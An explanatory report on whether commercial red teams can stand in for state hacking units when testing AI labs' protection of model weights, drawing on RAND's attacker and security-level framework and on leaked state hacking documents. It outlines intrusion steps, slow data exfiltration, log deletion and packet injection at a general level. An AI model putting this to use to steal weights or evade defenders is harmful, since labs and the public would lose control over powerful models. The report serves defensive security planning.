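# Commercial Red Teams Compared with State Hacking Units as Testers of AI Lab Security

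## Commercial red teams, state hacking units and AI labs

A commercial red team is a group of security specialists that an organisation pays to attack its computer systems and report how they got in. A state hacking unit is a government body, or a contractor working for one, that breaks into foreign computer systems to gather intelligence or commit sabotage. The two use many of the same methods, and some people leave government hacking units for private security firms. AI labs, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, have reason to hire red teams to guard against state units, because a state that copied a lab's model could run it without the lab's consent.

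### Penetration tests and red-team exercises

Security firms sell penetration tests and red-team exercises, which outsiders often confuse. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to find and exploit weaknesses in a defined set of systems, such as one web application or one office network. The *penetration testing* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes assessors "typically working under specific constraints" who try to defeat a system's security features. A red-team exercise starts from a goal, and the testers imitate a particular kind of attacker. They may try any route the agreed rules allow, and the defenders usually do not know that a test is under way. NIST's *red team exercise* definition covers attempts to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. In *Penetration Testing Versus Red Teaming* (2019), the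 Saudi central bank (SAMA) tells the institutions it supervises that a penetration test examines a limited scope thoroughly, while a red team tests the resilience of the whole organisation.

A company may buy a penetration test to check a new product, satisfy an auditor or vet a supplier. *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities* (2025), a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes a crowded market in which firms undercut one another on price. Red-team exercises cost far more, and regulation accounts for most of the demand. The Bank of England's CBEST scheme and the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act both provide for threat-led tests, which use scenarios based on intelligence about real attackers. The security company Prism Infosec, which did the research, approached 294 organisations and interviewed senior staff at 18, so the study reflects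 the views of a small group of sellers and in-house teams on their own market.

### The main state units

Most of the best-known state units grew out of signals intelligence, which governments gather by intercepting communications or entering computer systems. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) does this work, and its hacking arm is Tailored Access Operations (TAO). The NSA merged TAO into larger directorates in a reorganisation it launched in 2016, then revived the name in 2026, according to The Record's *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit*. TAO writes custom software for each target, including implants, which are hidden programs that give an intruder lasting access to a machine.

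GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, supplies staff to the National Cyber Force. Since 2020, the force has put them under one command with people from the Ministry of Defence and the Secret Intelligence Service, Britain's foreign spy agency. The force disrupts the networks of hostile states, terrorists and criminals, according to its *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023).

Israel's Unit 8200 handles signals intelligence and codebreaking. In *The Israeli Unit 8200*, Cordey (2019) describes it as the largest unit in the Israeli military and estimates that it has at least 5,000 people on active duty. Cordey worked from open sources and warned that their accuracy was never certain.

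Russia divides its state hacking among three services. The UK government's *Russia's FSB malign activity* (2023) describes two centres in the FSB, the state security agency. Centre 16 intercepts and decrypts messages and breaks into foreign systems. Centre 18 belongs to the counter-intelligence branch and has links to a group that targets British politicians. The SVR, the foreign intelligence service, concentrates on collecting secrets and staying hidden inside the networks it enters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Cyber Units* (2021). The UK government's *Profile* (2025) describes several units of the GRU, the military intelligence service. Unit 26165 steals information and sometimes leaks it. Unit 74455 specialises in sabotage and cut power to 230,000 people in Ukraine in 2015. The newer cyber wing of Unit 29155 also carries out destructive attacks, but with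 less discipline.

China's armed forces have a Cyberspace Force, responsible for cyber and electronic warfare, technical reconnaissance and influence operations, according to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025). The Ministry of State Security, which is the main civilian intelligence service, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, also give hacking work to private companies. One of these, i-Soon, worked with at least 43 of the two ministries' bureaus, the US authorities alleged in the FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025). The US Department of Defense attributes the 2024 intrusions into American telephone companies known as Salt Typhoon to a Chinese cybersecurity firm, and the NCSC's *UK and allies expose China-based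 technology companies for enabling global cyber campaign* links three China-based companies to a campaign against foreign governments and critical networks. (The NCSC, the National Cyber Security Centre, is the part of GCHQ that works on defence.)

These accusations come from rival governments, but if they are true, working for a private company does not limit what a hacker can do. The FBI says some of these contractors advertise ordinary security services, much like Western testing firms. They differ from those firms in who assigns their targets and whether the targets have agreed.

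### Why model weights are a target

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. RAND (2024), a US research organisation's study of how to protect weights, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write.

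A thief who holds the weights therefore does not need the training data or the research, and avoids nearly all of the computing cost. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND notes that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The developer also loses control over how the model is used. It can refuse requests and close accounts when the model runs on its own servers, but it cannot do this with a stolen copy or recall it. RAND counted at least one earlier case, and arguably two, of an irreversible leak of a leading model, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

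Stealing a model's weights can attract a state for reasons beyond the money it saves. US intelligence agencies called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" in their 2026 threat assessment and named China as the most capable competitor, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). In another of these annual assessments, they wrote that Beijing wants to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030, as reported in BusinessWorld's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*. This is evidence only of motive, since a government can want the lead in AI without ordering anyone to steal weights. It can also catch up in other ways, such as distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs without needing the stronger model's weights. If a company has already published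 a model's weights, no one needs to steal them.

### An intrusion from entry to theft

According to the UK government, FSB Centre 16 sent targeted phishing emails to people at American energy, nuclear, water and aviation organisations in March 2018. It captured their login details, used them to get into the organisations' systems and stole data. An attack on an AI lab could follow the same steps.

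An attacker first has to get into the lab's systems. One way is to send an engineer an email that seems to come from a supplier, with a link to a fake login page that captures the engineer's password. Another is to use an exploit, which is code or a method that turns a software flaw into access. Most flaws are known and have a fix, so exploits for them work only on machines that haven't been updated. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. According to the UK government, Unit 26165 used zero-days in Microsoft Outlook against Czech government institutions and the German Social Democratic Party.

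The attacker now has a foothold, perhaps one account on one laptop. A changed password could end the operation, so the attacker installs an implant or sets up another way back in. Security specialists call the time between an attacker's entry and discovery the dwell time.

The weights will not be stored on an ordinary laptop. To get wider access, the intruder reads internal documents, collects more passwords and moves from machine to machine towards accounts with greater privileges. Malicious software could set off an alarm at any of these steps, so a careful intruder prefers the administrative tools already on the victim's computers. This practice, known as living off the land, can look to a defender like an employee doing routine maintenance.

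The intruder's goal is to reach a system that stores the weights or loads them to run the model, and the intruder must then get the data out. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which RAND thinks makes copying easier to notice or prevent. An intruder who sends out only one megabyte a second to avoid notice needs between eleven and twelve days for a single terabyte. Sending it faster raises the risk of an alarm. For stronger protection, RAND recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave the storage system.

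Testers can skip some stages of an attack. In an assumed-breach test, the client gives them a working account or laptop at the start, as if a deceptive email had already succeeded. This saves paid days the team might otherwise spend waiting for someone to click. The test shows how far an intruder could get with that access, but not how hard it would be to gain.

### Five parts of capability

It took more than clever hacking to carry that intrusion through. An attacker's capability, whether the attacker is hostile or hired, has five parts:

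| Part | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Skill | What the people know how to do |
| Tools | Exploits, implants and the infrastructure to run them |
| Access | Routes into a target that skill at a keyboard does not open, such as an agent on the staff or a tampered delivery |
| Time | How long the operation can continue |
| Permission | What the law, the commander or the client allows |

Of a state hacking unit's strengths, skill moves most easily to other employers. Unit 8200 looks for recruits while they are still at school, selects for fast learning and critical thinking as well as technical ability, and trains them intensively. Cordey describes how many later found or join security companies. Some of the knowledge is also public. *Head of NSA's Elite Hacking Unit* (Ferran, 2016) reports that in January 2016 the head of TAO publicly explained how the unit works. But a government career is weak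 evidence of excellence. The UK government calls the cyber wing of Unit 29155 "ill-disciplined and haphazard" and describes it as mainly young recruits under experienced handlers.

An operator's skill also depends on colleagues. The NSA's 2016 reorganisation separated the people who write TAO's tools from the people who use them. Former staff told The Record that reuniting them should speed up operations against difficult networks. If that separation hurt operators within the NSA, one who leaves for a private firm and can no longer work with the agency's developers is probably hurt more.

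People who leave a state hacking unit cannot take its tools with them, because the tools are secret government property. Harold Martin, a contractor who worked in TAO for part of his time at the NSA, was sentenced in 2019 to nine years in prison for hoarding classified material at home, although investigators never found proof that he had shared it. Private firms build their own tools, but they have to pay for that work out of fees. Eleven interviewees in the DSIT study cited undisclosed in-house methods as a competitive advantage.

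A state can spread the cost of finding flaws and developing tools over many operations. Before China's military reforms, its hacking organisations each did this work separately. In *The Cyberspace Force*, Costello (2025) infers from recruitment notices, procurement records and similar open sources that they now share the flaws and tools. RAND notes that such reuse matters when measuring security in money. If a web browser exploit costs $500,000 to develop, a state that already owns one and can reuse it pays much less than that for its next attack.

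Access is harder still for a private firm to reproduce. In FRONTLINE's *How the NSA's Secret Elite Hacking Unit Works*, the security expert Bruce Schneier gives intercepting routers and servers at shipping ports as an example of TAO's work. The National Cyber Force can draw on GCHQ's worldwide intelligence and the Secret Intelligence Service's experience in recruiting and running agents. In April 2018 four men working for Unit 26165 travelled to The Hague to attack the network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons from close by. A former operator may have done such work and know exactly how it goes, but a private firm would not have the government's agents or intercepted cables.

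Contracts limit how long a commercial red team can work, even if the team is as patient as a state unit, because somebody has to pay for each extra week. By contrast, the NSA's leaked briefing *Tailored Access Operations* (2007) puts "a deep, persistent, and pervasive presence" on critical networks first among TAO's tasks. FSB Centre 16 has used one family of implants, Snake, for nearly two decades. RAND concludes that most of the groups capable of such long campaigns go undiscovered for years.

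The remaining difference is that red-team firms work only on systems whose owners have authorised the test. If the easiest way into a lab is through a supplier that has not agreed, the testers cannot use it. They also cannot use bribery, extortion or an agent placed among the lab's job applicants, as a spy agency might. RAND lists all three as ways to steal weights. State units have legal limits too, and the National Cyber Force stresses its own, but they do not need the target's consent.

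A client that consents to a test can give the red team system designs, source code and a working account, which a foreign service would have to steal or do without. RAND, which defines five categories of attacker and a security level for each, recommends this kind of help for the "elite external team" it wants at its middle level. It is uncertain how much this help can narrow the gap between commercial teams and state units. An account supplied by the client is a fair substitute for a stolen password, but a poor one for an unknown flaw in the system that checks passwords.

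A lab learns more about its security against state attackers when a private red team reaches the model weights than when the team fails. If the team succeeds, a better-equipped state unit could presumably do the same. A failed attempt shows only that these people, with these tools, did not get through in the time and by the routes they were allowed, and a state unit might still succeed.

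## Expert judgement on attackers and the testers to match them

States keep their best operations secret, so outsiders cannot directly measure how much more a state unit could do than a hired team. Researchers can instead use expert elicitation, which means asking people who have defended against such operations, or taken part in them, and combining their answers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to AI labs.

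### The interviews and the scores

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, though they give the number as 31 in their conclusion. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry and two specialised in insider threats. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four had previously worked at such companies. The government specialists have probably seen the most of state operations from the inside, but the published scores do not separate their answers from everyone else's.

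The study lists 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways of getting closer to a lab's weights, such as phishing, bribery or an armed break-in. For most, Nevo and colleagues found a real attack that had used the method. They also accepted a vector if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified that attackers had used it in cases that never became public. A few advanced state methods are on the list because of such testimony, which outsiders cannot check.

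The experts then estimated how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each vector, on a scale from 1 to 5. The scale divides probability into five equal bands, from up to 20 percent for a 1 to more than 80 percent for a 5. Nevo and colleagues showed the experts provisional scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where the experts could debate in person. The researchers discarded opinions that documented attacks contradicted.

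Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. Nevo and colleagues therefore describe each final score as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. A score of 3 could mean that the experts agreed on roughly even odds or that they split between 1 and 5.

### Five kinds of attacker

The study sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation:

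| Category | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups; also insiders, who have fewer resources but more access | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
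| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

OC4 and OC5 attackers also have advantages that they cannot buy. Both have legal cover from their government and can intercept communications, and OC5 attackers can also use access that their state has built up over decades.

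Each category has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. An SL3 system, for example, can probably stop OC3 attackers. The standard for SL5 is weaker: such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. For each level, Nevo and colleagues give a benchmark, a list of the protections they consider the minimum. They generally placed a protection at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it guards against. For instance, pressure on a lab through its investors first scores above 1 at OC4, and investor vetting first appears at SL4. A mistaken score can therefore put a protection at the wrong level.

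Nevo and colleagues do not score commercial red teams, so the place of these teams on the scale must be inferred. By the study's figures, a team of ten experienced testers with several months and $1 million would match a criminal group in OC3. More staff and money would not make it an OC4 attacker, because it would still lack a state's legal cover and intercepted communications. The scale also fits former intelligence operators at a private firm poorly. Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that they reduced funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure to a single measure, which works best when these rise together. Former operators may have the skill of an OC4 group but the time and money of an OC3 group, and none of the state's access.

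### Why a state's next attack is cheap

The budgets in the table cover only the operation. An OC4 attacker spends its $10 million on top of its existing "vast infrastructure". A red team with the same budget would have to build or rent its infrastructure out of that $10 million.

People often judge a system's security by what it would cost to break in. Nevo and colleagues argue that for a state that can reuse its exploits, the relevant cost is the marginal cost, which is the extra cost of one more operation.

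Suppose that a state uses a $500,000 browser exploit in 20 operations. The development cost averages $25,000 per operation, but once that money is spent, the state pays only to adapt the exploit to each new target and run the operation. Each use also risks a defender discovering the exploit. If that risk were 5 percent, the expected loss would be $25,000 per use. These numbers are illustrative, and the real saving depends on how long exploits stay usable.

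A private firm can also reuse its tools and spread their cost over many clients. Zero-days are harder for it to reuse than for a state unit, which has no duty to report flaws to its target. Clients pay testers to report weaknesses so that someone can fix them, and a firm that kept a flaw secret for its next test would leave its client exposed.

### Where states pull ahead

For the more ordinary steps of an intrusion, the experts saw little difference between large criminal groups and states. The gap is much wider for methods that need a standing programme, agents or physical access, as a selection of the scores shows:

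| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering, such as phishing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gaining wider access after entry | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having zero-days available at scale | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching networks with no outside connection | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Evading physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |
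| Placing an agent among job candidates | 1 | 3 | 5 |

If criminals can manage the first three methods, a strong private team presumably can as well. But the scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only basic, widely available protections. Criminals and states both reach the top of the scale against such a weak target, so the scores don't show any advantage that states would have against a better-defended lab.

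Nevo and colleagues write that eight vectors are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Their own table shows nine:

- deliberate backdoors in security products or standards
- model extraction, which means working out the weights from a model's answers
- side-channel attacks, which read secrets from signals such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions
- evading physical access controls
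- breaking into tamper-resistant hardware
- armed break-in
- military takeover
- placing agents among job candidates
- financial or legal pressure on the whole organisation

"Feasible" is a low bar here, since any score above 1 counts. Military takeover qualifies with a 2 for OC5 alone.

With a lab's consent, hired testers could try to extract a model, use side-channel attacks, evade access controls and attack hardware. They could not realistically carry out the other five attacks. A lab can discuss those in a planning exercise or build defences against them, but a red team can't show whether the defences would hold.

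The experts also agreed least about many of the methods that set states apart. Their opinions varied little on ordinary digital attacks but widely on physical intrusion, human intelligence, supply chains and unusual routes into data or networks, which include seven of the nine vectors above. They disagreed strongly about access to zero-days at scale too. Across all vectors, they agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5.

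There is some reason to think the scores for states are too low. Many of the national security experts told Nevo and colleagues that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A study that counted only published cases would miss these attacks, which is a good reason to ask insiders, but readers then have to trust the insiders' accounts.

Each score applies to a single operation, and an attacker who tries repeatedly is more likely to succeed at least once. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If each attempt had a 20 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would have an 89 percent chance of at least one success. A single red-team exercise with the same odds would have an 80 percent chance of failing, and the lab might take that failure as evidence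 that it is secure.

### What the study asks of testers

Nevo and colleagues ask only for internal reviews at SL1, but at SL2 an accredited outside organisation must review and penetration-test the system before the lab treats it as secure.

Testing requirements rise sharply at SL3, the level meant to stop major criminal groups and insiders. The lab's own security team tests continuously, and testers also try to get into its buildings. The lab also hires an elite external team that can convincingly imitate the relevant attackers. Its members should have a record of finding and exploiting flaws, and many will have worked for organisations that concentrate on offensive security research. Nevo and colleagues give the example of Google's Project Zero, which hunts for zero-days. The team gets substantial funding, the system's design and code, and employee credentials to test what an insider could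 do. It can also ask for any other access it needs to test a different part of the system.

At SL4, the external team also needs a "proven track record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services". A former member of a state hacking unit would presumably qualify, but so might an investigator who has spent years removing such units from clients' networks and has never attacked anyone. Other SL4 tests start from inside the protected area. In one, testers place software there that tries to copy itself and contact the internet. In another, a team with access to the server that stores the weights looks for creative ways to get data out.

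SL4 also puts some of the expertise in the lab's own security team, which should have about 100 people, including at least ten with hands-on experience of state-level attackers and a significant number able to find important zero-days. At SL5, Nevo and colleagues add a dedicated team that searches for zero-days and other flaws relevant to the system. They keep all the earlier requirements but do not add one for outside testers with the resources of an OC5 attacker.

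One requirement in the benchmark makes it less important for testers to have a state's exploits. From SL3 upwards, the lab must have independent security layers, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Testers examine each layer separately, and the failure of one counts as a failure of the whole system. A team without a zero-day for the outer layer can therefore start behind it and attack the next. Testing this way shows how much damage an unknown flaw would do, but not whether the flaw exists. It also assumes that the layers are independent, and an attacker who finds a weakness common to several of them could defeat the design.

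Testing some SL5 defences depends even less on the testers' skill. In one of the two proposed designs for storing weights, a completely isolated network may release no more than 50 gigabytes a month. Copying a terabyte at that rate would take 20 months. Nevo and colleagues advise labs that set such limits to assume that a thief needs a tenth of the file or less, because a compressed or partial copy may still be useful. That would cut the time to two months or less. Engineers don't need the NSA's tools to measure how fast data leaves a network, but they would still have to consider whether a state had tampered with the equipment that enforces the limit.

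All these demands are professional advice. Nevo and colleagues did not test whether a team that meets the SL4 description finds the weaknesses a foreign service would find, and they did not quantify "elite" or "substantial". One of them, Dan Lahav, is chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, according to the firm's page about the study, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Such a company could benefit from demand for elite outside testers, though that does not make the advice wrong.

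### Disagreement about the highest levels

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 protections were sufficient against every attacker, including the most capable states, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

A lab would buy very different tests depending on which side it believed. If SL3 is enough, an elite commercial team with generous access might be able to check most of what matters. If nothing stops an OC5 operation, defeating any red team is no evidence that a lab is safe from such an operation, and the lab would do better to spend its money on detecting a theft or limiting the damage. Nevo and colleagues set their benchmarks between the two positions. The interviews could not settle the question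 because neither side could point to a public case of an OC5 operation against a lab with SL5 protections. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues considered SL5 not yet achievable.

Experts disagreed most about measures at the top levels that would slow research or damage a lab's culture. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. They argued just as heatedly about limiting how fast data can leave systems that hold the weights. The experts also agreed more on which protections to include than on which contribute most to security. The study therefore cannot show how much of a lab's security would come from red teams and how much from, say, isolating its network.

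### Two sequels from 2026

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the framework from weights to the techniques and know-how that developers use to build better models. They kept the five attacker categories, listed 44 attack vectors and defined five matching levels of protection. They drew on 20 experts, ten who attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who contributed separately.

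A valuable technique may fit into a few sentences, and participants pointed out that it could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. They rated human intelligence and weaknesses in a lab's own staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for all five categories of attacker, including amateurs, but in the 2024 study every human intelligence vector scored 1 for amateurs. The two sets of scores do not measure quite the same thing. In 2026 the experts gave yes-or-no answers, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined and converted to a five-point scale. A middling score in 2026 may mean that the experts were divided, whereas a 3 in 2024 meant a 40 to 60 percent chance of success.

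This shifts red teams' attention from exploits to people. If the lab agreed, a firm could test whether employees talk too freely to a friendly stranger at a conference. It would find it harder to imitate an intelligence service that cultivates a researcher for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of the measures needed at the two highest levels, which include government-standard vetting of staff, may be impossible without government help.

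The second sequel concerns SL5 alone. In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of lab engineers, government specialists and data-centre operators, issued a first draft of a standard for that level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, adopted the 2024 definition of an OC5 attacker. They want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

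Thiergart and colleagues say they are unsure how much of this a private company can do alone. Their main doubt is about vetting staff. The draft has employees fill in a private version of the US government's background questionnaire for security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use. They call private vetting "inherently limited" and suggest that labs may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws. They also ask whether a lab's certification of its own secure buildings gives real assurance compared with government accreditation. Nevo and colleagues had already concluded that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo's later *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it.

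This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because some of the same people contributed to more than one of the documents. Sella Nevo and Henry Alexander Bradley worked on both RAND studies. Jason Clinton, Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables, three security experts acknowledged in the 2024 study for their contributions, also contributed to the draft standard.

The draft contains little about testers. It covers ten families of measures from NIST's catalogue of security controls but omits the assessment family, which includes penetration testing. Thiergart and colleagues restricted this version to measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and write that SL5 will need many others. Finding testers a lab can trust may take just as long. Under the draft, anyone without the highest internal clearance, including vendors, needs a constant escort in areas that hold protected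 systems. Nevo and colleagues want outside testers to have credentials, code and any other access they request. A lab that followed both would have to escort its red team throughout those areas or vet the testers as strictly as the people who look after the weights. Private companies may be unable to do this vetting well enough.

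## Leaked and official documents on state budgets, tools and access

Some of the experts' judgements about states draw on operations that never became public, but documents allow a partial check on those judgements. Governments publish parts of their cyber budgets, and since 2013 insiders and unidentified thieves have released thousands of internal files from American, British and Chinese hacking operations.

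Leaked files are better evidence that a state had a capability than that it lacked one. Most of the large leaks came from American agencies, and most of the files in them date from before 2017. No one has published a comparable collection from Russia's SVR or from inside China's Ministry of State Security. If a method does not appear in the leaks, the agency may have lacked it or developed it later, or the leaker may not have had access to files about it.

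### Budgets and staff

The most detailed public figures on state hacking come from the US intelligence agencies' secret 2013 budget, which journalists call the "black budget". Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave it to The Washington Post, whose story also ran in The Japan Times as *Secret documents detail U.S. war in cyberspace* (2013). American intelligence services carried out 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, and SecurityWeek reported that nearly 75 percent of them were against top-priority targets. The Post used "offensive" for operations that manipulate, disrupt or destroy data or computers, so the 231 do not include ordinary spying.

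Much of the spying came under a $652 million programme called GENIE, which placed implants in foreign computers, routers and firewalls. The agencies expected it to control at least 85,000 implants by the end of 2013, up from just over 21,200 in 2008. The NSA could get into far more machines than its staff had time to exploit. According to the Post, GENIE had 1,870 staff and in 2011 made full use of only 8,448 of the 68,975 machines with active implants, or about one in eight.

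On RAND's scale, an OC5 operation may use 1,000 people and $1 billion over several years. If it lasted three years, it would have taken more than half of GENIE's staff and about half of its annual budget, which fits RAND's view that even the most capable states run only a few such operations. RAND's estimate for OC4 is harder to reconcile with the budget, because more than 100 operations a year with 100 people each would need over 10,000 people, unless the same people worked on several at once. GENIE had less than a fifth of that number, although the United States had other hacking units and has spent more since.

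The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, publishes a yearly budget request for "cyberspace activities". The figures for fiscal year 2026 come from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025). The 2027 figures come from the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) and from MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

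| Request, in billions of dollars | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| All cyberspace activities | 15.1 | 20.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 9.1 | 12.1 |
| Cyberspace operations | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| Cyber Command's share of operations | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Research and development | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The request for operations rose by about 43 percent in a year, but it covers training and defensive work, such as sending teams to look for intruders on allies' networks, as well as breaking into foreign systems. The largest part of the total, cybersecurity, protects the department's own systems and suppliers. The table does not include all of the NSA's spending, because Congress funds most of the agency's foreign intelligence work through the secret budget that Snowden leaked. A present-day GENIE could therefore be several times larger or smaller than the original without changing any figure in the table.

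AI is a small budget item that has grown much faster than the others. Cyber Command, the US military's headquarters for cyber operations, asked for $138 million for AI in 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). An increase of 2,660 percent implies a budget of only about $5 million the year before. If AI can do some of the work of going through compromised machines, it could ease the staff shortage that held GENIE back.

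Governments say less about how many people their rivals employ. Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, writes as head of both Cyber Command and the NSA that China has built a "substantial cyberspace operations force". Sutton (2026), in *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*, tells Congress as the Pentagon's senior cyber official that China invests heavily in its cyber workforce. Neither gives a number. In April 2023 Christopher Wray, then FBI director, told a congressional committee that Chinese hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to one even if all those staff worked only on China. South Korea's defence ministry put North Korea's cyber force at about 6,800 people in its 2022 white paper. For comparison, Cyber Command's main operational force had about 6,200 people in 133 teams when it reached full strength in 2018.

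These officials were describing rivals, often while asking for money, and they did not all count the same jobs. A headcount may include translators, technicians and people who defend the state's own networks. The numbers are large enough that no commercial red team could match a whole state force, but a lab would face only the part the state assigned to it, and no public document gives the size of that part.

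Private employers, including red-team firms, can outbid the richest military in the world for individual operators. Sutton told Congress that the department had trouble keeping its most experienced operators "in the face of lucrative private-sector opportunities". Rudd wrote that the US force meets its readiness standards but is too small for the threat.

### What the arsenals held

In August 2016 a group that called itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools. It said it had taken them from the Equation Group, the security industry's name for a set of hackers whom researchers link to the NSA. Sam Biddle of The Intercept soon found strong evidence that the tools were genuine. The Shadow Brokers' copy of a tool called SECONDDATE contained a 16-character string that also appears in an unpublished NSA manual from Snowden's files, as the string operators should use with that tool.

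The first release had exploits and implants for firewalls from several makers, including Cisco, Fortinet and Juniper. Cisco confirmed that one of the exploits used a flaw it had not known about. In April 2017 the group released a set of Windows exploits and two systems for using them, FuzzBunch and DanderSpritz. FuzzBunch let an operator choose a target, an exploit and a payload from a menu, much as private testers do with the public toolkit Metasploit. DanderSpritz controlled a machine after entry. It could list the machine's security products and remove selected entries from the Windows event logs, which defenders use to work out what happened.

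In March 2017, WikiLeaks published the first part of Vault 7, a collection from the CIA's hacking division. Its 8,761 documents and files described tools for hacking phones, computers and Samsung televisions. Most were pages from an internal developer wiki, so they were more useful as evidence of how the developers worked than as a source of hacking tools. One page contained instructions to remove timestamps that matched American working hours, so that investigators could not use them to guess who wrote the code. A project called UMBRAGE kept a library of techniques copied from other people's malware.

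Good private developers could write many of these tools. Red-team firms also build sets of exploits, hide their implants from security products and borrow from public code. The agencies' advantage was the number of products they could attack at once. A red team that needs to get through a client's firewall must have an exploit for that model or find one before the contract ends, while the NSA could choose from a collection it already had.

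In an assumed-breach test, the client can partly make up for this by giving the testers an administrator's account on the firewall. The results may still be too favourable to the client, because a login with a valid account leaves different traces from an exploit that runs in the device's memory, and the defenders may be better at spotting the login.

### A contractor with modest means

The i-Soon leak makes state hacking look much less impressive. In February 2024 someone posted more than 500 of the Chinese contractor's files on GitHub, including contracts, sales brochures and employees' chats. *Unmasking I-Soon* (Cary and Milenkoski, 2024) reports that staff complained about low pay and that the company competed for small government contracts. The files list victims in at least 14 governments. The company earned about $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry and less for data from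 some other ministries. US prosecutors alleged in 2025 that it charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into.

On RAND's scale, those sums fit an individual professional or a criminal group, not a leading state-sponsored team. A Western red team could well have better-paid staff and newer equipment than i-Soon. But i-Soon, unlike such a team, could look for a badly defended ministry anywhere and sell whatever it found.

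i-Soon's description of itself is not fully reliable, because companies exaggerate in brochures and a contract price may not cover the full cost of a break-in. i-Soon may also have had help that its accounts do not show, since China requires technology companies to report newly found flaws in their products to the government within two days. Even so, the leak is good evidence that not every state-backed intruder is as capable as the NSA. A strong commercial team is probably a fair substitute for a company like i-Soon, at least for attacks over the internet.

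In 2023, news organisations published files from NTC Vulkan, a Moscow contractor that worked for the GRU and other Russian intelligence services. The files described one system for finding weak points across the internet and another for training people to attack railways and power plants. The journalists could not establish whether Russia had used the systems in real attacks, so the files are better evidence of what its services wanted to buy than of what they used.

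### Answering before the real server

A rich company could in principle buy many of the things in those budgets and arsenals. It could not lawfully buy a hidden position on someone else's network, which states can get by secret agreement, by law or by breaking in. The NSA's QUANTUM system could use such a position to attack a person who had opened no suspicious email and visited only ordinary websites. States can also tamper with hardware on its way to a buyer.

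In its best-known form, QUANTUM INSERT, the attack worked as follows:

1. A sensor on an internet cable watched passing traffic for signs of the target, such as a cookie that identified the target's account on a popular website.
2. When the target's browser asked for a web page, the sensor alerted a second machine, which operators called the shooter.
3. The shooter sent the browser a forged reply that seemed to come from the real website.
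4. The browser accepted the forged reply because it arrived first, and discarded the genuine one as a duplicate. The forgery then sent the browser to an NSA server, part of a system called FOXACID, which tried to exploit it.

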